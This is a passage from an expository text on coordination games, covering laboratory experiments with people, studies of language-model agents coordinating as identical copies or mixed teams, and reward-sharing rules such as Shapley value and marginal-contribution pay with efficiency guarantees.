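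From these figures, Heinemann and colleagues estimated the chance of successful coordination in a wide range of games, and they could often predict the result with a reasonable error rate. They also worked out the best choice for someone who knew how the participants behaved, and it was close to the global-game solution. The theory is therefore a good guide for a person deciding whether to join, even though it leaves out much of what drives individual choices. In their data, choices varied with age, risk aversion and a taste for new experiences.

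Both findings can be right. The bonus experiment shows that a group can escape the outcome the payoffs favour if something makes all its members try at once. Without such an event, the uniform-belief test gives a reasonable first guess, especially for large groups.

### Entering a crowded market

People handle crowding much better than complementarity, at least as a group. In a *market-entry game*, each player decides whether to enter a market with limited room. Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska (2026), in *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games*, give the usual payoff rule. Everyone receives a fixed amount, and each entrant also receives

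h × (capacity − number of entrants),

which is negative when the market is too full. Take 12 players, a capacity of 6 and an h of $1. With five entrants, each gains $1, and a sixth would gain nothing by joining. With six entrants nobody gains, but nobody loses either. These are the stable assignments, and the potential is highest at both.

Selten and Güth analysed games of this kind in 1982, and Rapoport and colleagues ran experiments with them in the 1990s. According to *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), total entry in these experiments comes close to capacity, but it is hard to predict what any one person will do.

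This happens because total entry corrects itself and individual roles do not. If too many people enter, they earn less than those who stayed out, and some stop entering. Near capacity, entering and staying out pay almost the same, so nobody has a strong reason to prefer either. Bou Dagher and colleagues show this with a mathematical model in which players become more likely to enter after rounds in which entering paid off. In the model, average entry soon approaches capacity. Much later, chance differences in experience divide the players into some who almost always enter and some who almost never do. The same order appears in experiments.

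Entry at capacity matches the prediction, but it leaves the group worse off than if fewer people entered. With 12 players and a capacity of 6, three entrants would gain $3 each, or $9 in total. Five would gain $5 in total, and six would gain nothing. The price of anarchy measures this loss from crowding, which occurs even though people respond sensibly to their own payoffs.

People can sometimes divide roles by taking turns. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which two players earned nothing if they picked the same option. If they picked different options, one earned more than the other. Pairs who could watch each other move towards an option took turns at the better one much more often than pairs who chose at the same moment, and some alternated almost perfectly. The four agents with tasks A and B would also earn more by taking turns at A, averaging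 3.5 each per round, compared with 3 when all four work on B.

### Several projects at once

A team often has to choose among several threshold tasks and find enough people for one. *Donor Coordination in Project Funding* (Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi, 2014) studied this with groups of four students in Bologna, who played 12 rounds together. Each student had 55 tokens per round. A token kept in a private account earned its owner 2 points. If a project received at least 132 tokens, it earned every group member 1 point for each token in it, plus a bonus that was usually 30 points. If it received fewer, the contributors lost those tokens.

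With a single project, an equal share of the threshold is 33 tokens. If all four students contribute it, each earns 206 points, compared with 110 if nobody contributes. The uniform-belief test still predicts that nobody will. A student who thinks it equally likely that zero, one, two or three of the others will contribute a share gives the project a one-in-four chance of success. The expected return on contributing 33 tokens is then about 40 points, while the private account would return 66. Yet 9 of the 12 groups reached the threshold in the first round, so these students were more optimistic about the three strangers in their group than the test assumes.

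Corazzini and colleagues gave other groups four projects to choose from. Each row of the table covers 12 groups.

| Projects on offer | Reached a threshold in round 1 | Reached a threshold, all rounds | Average contribution (tokens) | Average earnings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 75% | 81% | 37.4 | 189 |
| Four, one with a larger bonus than the rest | 75% | 81% | 36.2 | 188 |
| Four identical, one suggested at random | 58% | 63% | 30.2 | 166 |
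| Four identical | 0% | 48% | 28.3 | 143 |
| Four, one with a smaller bonus than the rest | 0% | 38% | 27.2 | 130 |

Offering four identical projects instead of one lowered contributions by about a quarter, although each was as good as the single project, because students found it harder to coordinate. Two students can contribute at most 110 tokens, which is too few to fund a project, so at least three must choose the same one. If each of the four students puts all their tokens into a project chosen at random, the chance that at least three pick the same one is about 20%. If each gives only 33 tokens, all four must pick the same project, and the chance is under 2%.

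Failure then discouraged further contributions. Students contributed about 8 tokens more after a round in which their group had reached a threshold. Controlling for past success removes much of the difference between the treatments. In the first four rounds, groups with four identical projects earned an average of 104 points, less than if they had kept all their tokens. Over time many groups settled on one project, and from the fifth round on they reached a threshold more than half the time.

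The problem disappeared when one project paid a bonus of 30 and the others paid 20. Almost all the money went to the better project, and the groups did as well as those with only one project. A random suggestion on the screen also drew nearly all the contributions to one project, but more people gave nothing. The success rate with the suggestion was between the rates for one project and for four identical projects. Over all 12 rounds, Corazzini and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from either, though the suggestion clearly helped at the start.

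Groups can fail to coordinate on a project that stands out if it is worse than the others. When one project offered a bonus of 30 points and three offered 40, a group could easily have agreed on the one that stood out. Its members instead tried for the higher bonus, scattered their tokens and earned 130 points a round. Groups that had only the 30-point project earned 189, so adding better options made people worse off.

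Giving groups enough money for every project did not help. In another version, each student had 220 tokens, more than the threshold of any project. Groups reached at least one threshold in 77% of rounds but all four in only 24%. They contributed 44% of their tokens, compared with 68% in groups with a single project. When one person can fund a project alone, the risk of failure is lower, but people are more tempted to let others pay.

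People may also disagree about which project is best. In *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues gave group members different amounts of money and different preferences. Groups tended to choose, and successfully fund, the project that their richest member preferred, without anyone needing to bribe or mislead the others. A plausible reason is that a project needs the richest member's money more than anyone else's, which makes that member's favourite the obvious one to coordinate on. This solves the coordination problem, but the outcome may suit the other members badly. *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods* (Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani, 2019) examines groups that can hand the decision to an intermediary.

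### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

The stakes in these experiments were small. A student in the Texas game who picked 7 instead of 1 risked 60 cents a round, and could earn at most about $35 in a two-hour session. The Bologna students earned about €20 in 50 minutes. People might be more careful when a job or a year's work depends on the result, or they might put more effort into finding an agreement. The experiments that raised the stakes gradually suggest that a sudden jump to high stakes makes coordination harder.

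Success rates also depend heavily on the exact payoffs. In an earlier experiment by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker, groups reached the threshold only 15% to 31% of the time. Corazzini and colleagues think their bonus explains why their groups succeeded more often with a single project. These experiments are therefore a safer guide to the direction of an effect, such as the harm done by adding identical projects, than to its size.

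Laboratory groups also lack most of what real teams use to coordinate. Their members have just met, cannot talk and cannot replace anyone. Weber notes that large firms often coordinate well, although laboratory groups of 12 or more almost never do when they start at full size. Slow growth may be part of the reason. Firms that fail to coordinate may also go out of business, so we mostly see the ones that succeeded.

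Field evidence fits the experiments but can't confirm them. In August 2013, about 56% of projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter failed to reach their target. Some may have failed because donors spread their money across too many projects, but others were probably unattractive. Kickstarter donors also risk less by backing the wrong project, because they aren't charged if it fails, whereas the Bologna students lost their money.

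Brandts and Cooper cite Knez and Simester's case study of Continental Airlines, which recovered in the mid-1990s after it introduced a bonus for on-time arrivals. A late flight ties up gates and crews that other flights need, so one group's extra effort achieves little if the others stay slow. Knez and Simester think the company-wide bonus assured employees that their colleagues would work harder too. The bonus worked this way in the four-person firms, but the study of a single airline has no comparison group without the bonus.

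## What language-model agents do

Developers now build many teams of agents from language models, which are programs that learn to write from large amounts of text. Often all the agents in a team are copies of one model, so they tend to reason alike. This should help when they need to make the same choice and hurt when they need to make different ones. The four-agent example requires both kinds of choice, because three agents have to meet on B while one stays on A.

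### Matching and differing with a copy

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this on 16 language models and 301 people. Participants answered 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One group only had to give a valid answer. A second group earned a reward if their answer matched a partner's, and a third if the two answers differed. Partners won or lost together and could not communicate. Each model answered each question 50 times in each condition, giving 28,800 answers. The table shows how often partners gave the same answer.

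| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

When rewarded for giving the same answer, copies of one model did so more than twice as often as people did. When rewarded for giving different answers, the copies still gave the same answer about a quarter of the time, while people almost never did.

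Both results follow from how predictable a model is. If a model names Paris 80% of the time and rarely repeats any other city, two copies agree about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). They therefore succeed about 64% of the time when they need to match, and fail about as often when they need to differ. Copies of Gemma 3 27B, which was almost fully predictable, agreed 92% of the time when rewarded for matching and 93% of the time when rewarded for differing.

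In the reasoning they wrote before answering, most models correctly looked for well-known answers when they had to match and obscure ones when they had to differ. But copies that look for an obscure answer often choose the same one. Copies differed more often when Ballestero and colleagues told the models to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, and two copies then agreed only 12% of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed the agreement rates by only about two percentage points.

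Raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, lowered agreement in all three conditions, so copies got better at differing and worse at matching.

### Beating the equilibrium in one-shot games

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of games, including some where the players' interests conflict. Sinishaw and colleagues ran about 53,000 games with 13 models. Copies of one model played each game once, without communicating or seeing earlier results. Each copy was told that the others ran the same model and that it should maximise its own reward. The researchers rotated the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first one would not look like coordination.

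The researchers scored each result from −1 to +1. The highest total payoff in the payoff table scores +1, the lowest scores −1, and the total in the worst equilibrium where all players use the same strategy scores 0. In Skyrms's stag hunt, two stag hunters would score +1, two hare hunters 0, and one of each −1. If a game instead gives two players 1 each for choosing different options and nothing for choosing the same one, players who toss coins score 0 on average, those who always differ score +1, and those who always match score −1.

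The two-player games covered seven scored types. Each player had two to ten options, and each game was repeated 12 to 30 times. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly all of them. Gemini reached the best possible total in five of the seven types. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three: the prisoner's dilemma, a game about contributing to a shared benefit, and a game where both players want to match but each prefers a different option.

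The other 11 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt and the game of shared contributions. But in games where players had to choose different options, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5, so copies of each model must usually have chosen the same one. Larger open-weight models did not consistently score higher than smaller ones, and adding options made little difference.

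Most of the models also scored above 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, although each player gets a higher payoff by defecting. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) offers a justification, which treats an agent's decision to switch strategies as evidence that a similar agent will switch too. In Skyrms's version of the dilemma, two players who keep cooperating get 3 each. A player who stops cooperating gets 4 if the other continues, but 2 if the other also stops. Switching therefore has a lower expected payoff than cooperating if the other player is more than 50% likely to switch too. Exact copies are certain to switch together, so they should use whichever shared strategy has the highest payoff.

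Teams did much worse than pairs. In the team games, four to six agents formed two teams, and a team's earnings depended on how many members of each team chose each option. Sinishaw and colleagues ran each game eight or nine times. They left out the two commercial models because of the cost, so the study doesn't show whether those models' success would carry over to teams.

In a congestion game with two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 E4B scored about 0.5, while eight of the other models scored below 0. The threshold game, where each team had to reach its own target number, was the only type of game in which every model beat the equilibrium, with scores from 0.06 to 0.59.

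Scores fell sharply with three options. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 E4B kept clearly positive scores only in the threshold game (0.21 and 0.24), and the other models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because there are more possible splits. Three teammates can split between two options in 4 ways and among three options in 10, so it is harder to guess what the others will do.

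### Conventions that copies don't share

Copies of the same model sometimes fail to coordinate too. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) built nine small problems in which two agents share one reward and cannot practise together or agree on anything beforehand. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each paired with a copy of itself, failed often in seven of the nine.

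In one problem, Alice sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The pair gains 10 for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without penalty by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The light helps only if both agents attach the same meaning to it. If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability p, signalling has an expected payoff of 20p − 10. Removing the wall always yields 5, so Alice should signal only if she is more than 75% sure of being understood.

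Gemini 3 Pro always switched the light on for a cat, so its copies interpreted each other's signals correctly. In a game with Gemini as Alice, GPT-5.2 took a light to naturally mean a dog, and the pair lost.

Hayler and colleagues also gave each model the same starting position 100 times. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When they told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it switched on the light regardless of which animal it saw, which gives Bob no information. Playing with a copy helps with matching only if the same option stands out to every copy. Here, being told about the copy made GPT-5.2 more confident in a convention that it did not have.

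Adding an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions lowered the failure rate in six of the nine problems for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made agents too cautious in problems where they could have developed a convention during the game.

### Telling the copies apart

If copies of a model make the same choices because they are identical, a small difference between them should help them choose differently. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Theory of Scene* with two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and eight targets. In each of up to ten rounds, both agents simultaneously choose a target without communicating. In some games, only one agent may select each target, and in others, both must select it together. The pair succeeds if it completes all eight targets.

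Yuan and colleagues prove that two copies cannot reliably choose different targets if nothing distinguishes them. If both choose among eight targets with the same probabilities, they pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time, and they reach that limit when every target is equally likely. The limit falls to 5/6 with six targets left, 3/4 with four and 1/2 with two, so the chance of finishing all four rounds without a collision is at most 27%.

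They then prompted the agents to work out which targets to share and which to divide, and varied only the labels that distinguished the two agents. Each row of the table covers 150 games of each kind.

| Labels | Temperature | Success when agents must differ | Success when agents must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7% | 100% |
| None | 1 | 11.3% | 100% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 0 | 92.7% | 100% |
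| "Leader" and "Follower" | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Labeling the agents fixed the problem when adding randomness did not, but the labels worked only with the fuller prompt. With a simpler prompt at temperature 0, agents labeled Leader and Follower never finished a game in which they had to make different choices.

Other differences between agents can hurt coordination as much as they help it. With a standard prompt, the agents succeeded in 41% of the games where they had to choose different targets and 97% of those where they had to choose the same one. When Yuan and colleagues showed one agent the list of targets in reverse order, success rose to 95% in the first kind of game and fell to zero in the second, probably because each agent still started near the top of its own list.

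Labels may also explain the high scores of the commercial models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games where players had to differ, but two players who use the same probabilities can't score above about 0. Its copies must have acted on something that distinguished them, most likely their positions as Player 1 and Player 2.

In the four-agent example, copies that couldn't tell themselves apart would all choose B with the same probability. The best probability is about 95%, which produces 12.2 on average, barely more than the 12 the team gets when everyone chooses B. With numbered agents and a rule that agent 1 takes A, the team could produce 14. But the two agents in Yuan and colleagues' games succeed or fail together, whereas if the four agents keep their own earnings, agent 1 would still gain by moving to B despite the numbering.

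### Crowding over many rounds

Agents that play repeatedly can see how crowded each option was and might learn to spread out. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four agents decide in each round whether to use a resource with room for one or two of them. The game is a version of Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, about a bar worth visiting only when it isn't too full. An agent earns 1 if it goes when there is room for everyone who came or stays away when there isn't, and otherwise loses 1. The agents could not communicate, but they knew the capacity and saw recent attendance.

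Mori and Johnson ran the game 43 times, for 30 to 100 rounds each. Larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. Mori and Johnson compare these rates with those of agents that use the resource at random, just often enough to fill it on average. Three such agents would overload a resource with room for one in 26% of rounds, and four would overload a resource with room for two in 31%.

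Random agents that hold back for the sake of the group are a demanding standard for agents told to maximise their own payoff. If self-interested agents all go with the same probability, the equilibrium for three agents with room for one is to go half the time, which overloads the resource in 50% of rounds. For four agents with room for two, the overload rate is 57%. The smaller models did about as well as these self-interested random agents, and only the larger models did clearly worse. The runs also differed in other ways, so model size may not be the only cause.

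Agents that reason similarly crowd together because they all see the same history. If the bar was nearly empty last time, each agent may conclude that now is a good time to go, and they all turn up. If it was full, they all stay away. Their choices would partly cancel out if they decided independently. As a group, people in market-entry experiments avoid this problem.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents play a *minority game*, varying how many ran the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In each round, the agents chose one of two sides at the same time. Those on the less popular side each earned 1, and the others each lost 1. The agents saw the winning sides of the last three rounds but not which models the others ran, and they could not communicate. Each mixture of models played two or three runs of 100 rounds,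 and the table gives the average payoff per round over the last 50.

| Agents running the stronger model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each stronger agent | – | −0.13 | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.46 | −0.40 |
| Payoff to each weaker agent | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.13 | – |

Agents tossing coins would lose about 0.25 per round, while with a perfect split of five and six they would lose only 0.09 each. A single stronger agent did somewhat better than the rest, although with three runs this could easily be chance. Two or three stronger agents had no advantage, and six did much worse than the weaker agents in their group. A group of only stronger agents did worse than coin tossing would.

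Chong and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple model. The weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, and each stronger agent leans much more reliably towards the other. Suppose we count a choice of one side as +1 and of the other as −1. On average, a weaker agent adds about 0.078 in its direction and a stronger agent about 0.474 in the opposite direction. The stronger agents therefore outweigh the others once their share of the group is above

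0.078 / (0.078 + 0.474) = 14%.

Beyond that point, they form the very majority they need to avoid. In the experiment their advantage vanished at a share of about 13%.

The six stronger agents could have beaten the weaker agents by 0.36 per round if they had divided themselves between the two sides as well as possible. Instead they lost by 0.33, close to the 0.30 predicted for agents that all follow one rule. Six of 11 agents form a majority whenever they act together, whatever rule they follow, so the result is better evidence that the stronger agents reason alike than that they are good at predicting what others will do.

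Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number each round, which it could use to vary its choice, though few choices followed the number. The stronger agents' choices became less alike in two of the three mixtures with more than one stronger agent, but their advantage did not return.

Thinking harder about the others can also make crowding worse. Yuan and colleagues studied a game in which five agents repeatedly harvest from a shared stock, such as a fishery, and each benefits from what it takes. The stock collapses if it falls too low. They ran 150 games with each of several prompts. The stock survived for an average of 32% of the 12 rounds when the prompt asked agents to predict the others' actions, compared with 85% under the prompt about sharing and dividing. Expecting others to harvest gave each agent a reason to harvest first.

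### Settling who gets a contested goal

Copies of the same model ought to struggle when each agent needs a different goal. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) got around this in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* by turning the choice into a matching problem. In their simulation, two to six robots on a 20 × 20 grid must reach the same number of goals, one robot to each, as quickly as possible. Each robot's choices are controlled by a copy of the same model. The robots rank the goals and exchange rankings once. If several want the same goal, each independently names the robot that should have it. They all receive the same payoff, and the prompt tells them that the others are identical models.

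Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both would rather have G. If robot 2 gets it, both robots finish within 5 steps, but if robot 1 gets it, robot 2 needs 8. Both robots have all four distances, so both can work out that robot 2 should have G.

The study used seven open-weight models, with five runs on each of 100 maps, and produced 8,511 conflicts. Five of the seven models agreed on a winner at the first attempt in more than 90% of their conflicts. The rate was 99.0% for Gemma 4 12B and 96.6% for Gemma 4 E4B, but 70.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 60.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Robots that disagreed tried once more, and if they disagreed again, a random draw decided the winner.

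For all seven models, this procedure shortened the average time until the last robot arrived by 0.3 to 2.8 steps compared with a fixed rule that gave every contested goal to the lowest-numbered robot. With the two Gemma 4 models, that time was about 13.8 steps, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment. The Qwen2.5-VL 7B robots agreed in 96% of conflicts, but they ran into more than twice as many conflicts as the Gemma 4 robots did and still took 15.4 steps.

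The common payoff probably matters a great deal here. If each robot cared only about its own journey, both robots in the example would have a reason to name themselves.

### Mixed teams and longer tasks

Mixing models makes agents less alike, so it should help them choose differently but make it harder for them to choose the same thing. Ballestero and colleagues found both effects. Pairing different models cut unwanted agreement from 27% to 8%, but also cut wanted agreement from 72% to 52%.

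In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested teams of three agents in a survival game called ALEM. The agents explore, mine, build and fight for up to 10,000 steps, and they can message each other. Some jobs need two or three agents to act at the same moment, and others need one agent to finish what another has started. Each agent has its own reward, and only those who take part in a joint job earn its bonus.

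Teams of three copies of the same model earned only about 6% of the maximum reward on average, across 13 models with 10 or 20 runs at each difficulty. Skill at the ordinary parts of the game did not guarantee coordination. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the ordinary reward but only 4.2% of the reward for joint jobs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% and 17.5%, respectively. When the agents could not exchange messages, Gemini's share of the joint reward fell to 5.3%, even though the teammates were copies of the same model.

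Tessera and colleagues also ran six mixed teams on the hardest setting. All six earned less from joint jobs than the same models had earned in teams of copies, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Their ordinary rewards were 1.1 points higher on average. This fits the shared-reasoning explanation, because joint jobs require agents to choose the same target and the right moment. But six teams is a small sample, and changing which model played which role altered one team's result considerably.

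### Cooperation in repeated games

Agents who meet repeatedly can earn more than the one-round equilibrium by holding back for each other's sake. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested whether copies of Gemini Pro do so without communicating. In one game, each agent chooses how much to produce and earns

own production × (15 − total production).

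In equilibrium, two agents each produce 5 and earn 25. If both produced 3.75, they would earn about 28 each, but either could then gain by producing more.

When the prompt told agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only, their play converged to the equilibrium. When it instead concerned total payoff over many rounds and suggested that all could gain, they moved towards cooperation. Both agents started by producing 5. One cut its production to 4 in the second round, the other followed in the third, and by the fifth both were producing 3.75. When Yao and colleagues made one agent overproduce, the other raised its production too, then returned to 3.75 after its partner had cut back. Cooperation faded as the end approached, and in the last round an agent made the choice with the highest immediate payoff.

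Much of the agents' cooperation came from the prompt. In a second game, agents bid for shares of a resource, and the prompt said that everyone would gain if all of them bid less. It also told them to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones. When the prompt mentioned the repeated rounds but gave no such advice, agents changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. The prisoner's dilemma results in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* are better evidence that models will cooperate without such advice, because the prompts there only told each copy to maximise its own reward against a copy of itself.

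Larger groups also cooperated if the agents could see what each of the others had done. If they saw only the total, they behaved erratically, although the others' choices affected their payoffs only through that total. Showing four copies who did what, and not only how many worked on each task, would probably help them take turns on task A.

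## Changing how the reward is shared

A designer who cannot control how agents reason can still change their rewards. The mildest change keeps the tasks and their values the same and alters only how the agents on a task divide its value. In the four-agent example, equal sharing undermines the best assignment because the agent on A can get 3 by joining B, where it adds nothing. A rule that ties each agent's reward more closely to what it adds should remove that incentive.

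### Four ways to divide a task's value

Suppose a strong agent working alone on a task would produce 10 and a weak agent alone would produce 4. Together they would produce 12, because some of their work overlaps. Four common rules would reward them as follows.

| Rule | Strong agent | Weak agent | Total paid | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 6 | 6 | 12 | Who took part |
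| In proportion to contribution | 8.57 | 3.43 | 12 | The quality of each agent's work |
| Shapley value | 9 | 3 | 12 | What every possible group would produce |
| Marginal contribution | 8 | 2 | 10 | What the team would produce without each agent |

Equal sharing needs the least information, but it gives the strong agent only 6, and the team would lose 8 without that agent. If the strong agent could earn 7 on a task of its own, it would leave, and the total value would drop from 12 to 11. The agent would stay under each of the other rules.

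The Shapley value, as explained earlier, averages what an agent adds over every possible order of arrival. The strong agent adds 10 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so it gets 9. For a team of n agents, agent i receives the sum, over every group T that leaves i out, of

|T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! × (value of T with i − value of T).

The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of T come before i. The payments always add up to the value of the task.

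Marginal-contribution pay gives each agent the value it would add if it arrived last. The total paid is less than the task is worth when the agents' work overlaps, and more when they need each other. For example, three agents on task B, which is worth 12, would get 12 each, while the Shapley value gives them 4 each.

Shapley values also take more work to compute than marginal contributions. With ten agents, marginal contributions require ten comparisons with the full team, while exact Shapley values require the value of all 1,023 possible groups. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines when marginal contributions can approximate Shapley values in teams of AI agents. They are a reliable proxy if the agents' skills overlap little, but a poor one for an agent such as a second checker of the team's answers, whose contribution depends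 heavily on whether the first checker is already on the team.

### Why paying the marginal contribution guarantees half

If returns diminish and each agent earns at least its marginal contribution, every stable assignment is worth at least half as much as the best one. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović prove this in *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments*. Marginal-contribution pay and the Shapley value both meet the condition on pay. Sharing in proportion to quality also meets it if a project's value depends only on the total quality of the work. Equal sharing can fail it when agents differ, as in the example with the strong agent.

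The proof compares the stable assignment with the best one:

1. Start from the stable assignment. Imagine that the agents, one after another, take on the work they would do in the best assignment on top of what they do now.
2. Once all of them have done so, the team is doing all the work in the best assignment and possibly more. Together, the additions are therefore worth at least the gap between the best total and the current one.
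3. Each agent's addition is no larger than what it would add by really switching now, on its own. Under diminishing returns, the same work adds more when fewer others have contributed, and the later agents in the line add theirs on top of everyone else's extra work.
4. An agent that really switched would earn at least what it added. Since the assignment is stable, the agent must already earn at least that much.
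5. The current payoffs therefore add up to at least the gap. They cannot add up to more than the current total, so the best total is at most twice the current one.

Step 3 fails for a threshold task. When all four agents are on A, the first two to take on extra work on B add nothing and the third adds 12. An agent that switches alone would therefore add nothing, so it can't tell from its payoff what the group is missing.

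The guarantee survives when agents don't know each other's abilities. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović assume that each agent's skills and time are private and drawn independently from distributions that everyone knows. An agent then can't tell which job it would have in the best assignment, because that depends on the others. But it could draw an imaginary set of colleagues from the known distributions and do the job it would have in the best assignment for that team. In equilibrium, the agent must expect to earn at least as much as it would by doing this, which is enough to prove that the guarantee holds on average.

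The guarantee also covers agents who keep learning and never settle, because step 4 of the proof compares an agent's payoff with only one fixed alternative, its job in the best assignment.

### How good the guarantee is

No better general guarantee is possible for these rules. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović show this with the example from the first section, where sharing in proportion to quality leads all the players to work on the same project. Suppose there are ten players, each with one unit of effort. One project is worth about 1 and needs hardly any effort, while each of the other nine yields just under 0.09 per unit of effort.

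If all ten players put all their effort into the easy project, each gets 0.1. A player who moved a little effort to another project would lose 0.09 per unit moved and gain slightly less than that. So everyone stays, and the team produces 1. The team would produce about 1.81 if each player worked on a different project, and the ratio between the two outputs approaches 2 as the number of players grows. Everyone working on the easy project is the only equilibrium, so there is no better one to help the players find.

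The loss in this example depends on having one very easy project among hard ones. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović also study projects that are equally hard, in the sense that a 1% increase in total quality always raises a project's value by the same percentage. The value then has the form

w × Qᵅ,

where Q is the total quality, w is the importance of the project and α lies between 0 and 1. Projects may differ in w but not in α. If agents share in proportion to quality, every stable division of effort produces at least

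2^(1 − α) / (2 − α)

of the best total. This fraction never falls below 94%, a sharper result than the price of anarchy of 1.25 mentioned earlier. When the agents are identical and all divide their effort in the same way, the loss disappears, because the split that suits each agent is also the best split for the team.

Some designers can only rank contributors, as a website does when it puts one answer above another. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović study a rule that splits the reward among the ranked places in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With three contributors, the shares are about 55%, 27% and 18%. If the ranking follows marginal contributions, the best total is at most 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) times the equilibrium total. For ten players that factor is about 3.9, which is this high because the rule uses only the order of the contributions, not their size.

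### When effort is costly

So far agents have had a fixed amount of effort to allocate. If they can also decide how hard to work, sharing the reward in proportion to contribution can waste nearly all the benefit. In an example from the same paper, n agents work on one project worth √Q, where Q is their total effort, and each unit of effort costs 1. The best total effort is 1/4, which produces 0.5 at a cost of 0.25, for a net value of 0.25.

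An agent who is paid in proportion to effort earns the average return, 1/√Q, on each unit. An extra unit adds only half that much to the project, and the rest of the agent's reward for it comes out of the others' shares. Agents therefore keep working until the average return has fallen almost to the cost. With ten agents, total effort is about 0.90 and the project is worth 0.95, but the net value is 0.0475, less than a fifth of the maximum. With 100 agents, it is about a fiftieth of the maximum. The project produces more than it would at the best level of effort, so a designer who measured only output would miss this loss.

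This collapse happens only when costs rise in a straight line with effort. If each extra hour costs more than the one before, agents stop while their reward is still well above their total cost. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović show that when cost grows with the square of effort, the net value is at least a third of the best possible, however many agents there are. The more steeply cost rises, the closer this guarantee gets to one half, which is the guarantee for agents with a fixed amount of time.

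Paying each agent its exact marginal contribution would solve the linear example. An agent's pay would rise by what its effort added to the project, so the agent would stop adding effort where the team would want it to. Ten agents would receive about 0.26 in total for a project worth 0.5. This works because the designer keeps the other 0.24, whereas the rules in the theorem distribute the project's full value.

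### Marginal-contribution pay with four agents

In the four-agent example, marginal-contribution pay makes the best assignment stable.

| Agents on B | Pay to each agent on B | Pay to each agent on A | Total pay | Total value | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 38 | 14 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 | 12 | No |

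With three agents on B, the agent on A earns 2 and would earn nothing by joining them. An agent on B would drop from 12 to nothing by moving to A. If all four are on B, none is indispensable, so any of them would gain by moving to A.

Each agent is paid the total value with it minus the total value without it. Its choice of task doesn't affect the total without it, so when it switches, its pay changes by exactly as much as the total value. The total value is therefore a potential function, so for any set of tasks, the best assignment is stable and the price of stability is 1.

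The rule removes the crowding loss but not the coordination failure, so the price of anarchy is still 7. Assignments with no agents or one agent on B are also stable, because a single agent who moves there adds nothing and earns nothing.

The bad assignments are easier to leave than under equal sharing, where an agent that tried B alone gave up 0.5. With marginal-contribution rewards it gives up nothing, because four agents on A are all redundant and earn nothing, just as an agent alone on B does. If agents choose at random between options with equal rewards, log-linear learning with a high β takes about nine decisions on average to get from all on A to three on B, compared with about 320 under equal sharing when β was 5. If working on B reduced an agent's payoff even slightly, the barrier would return.

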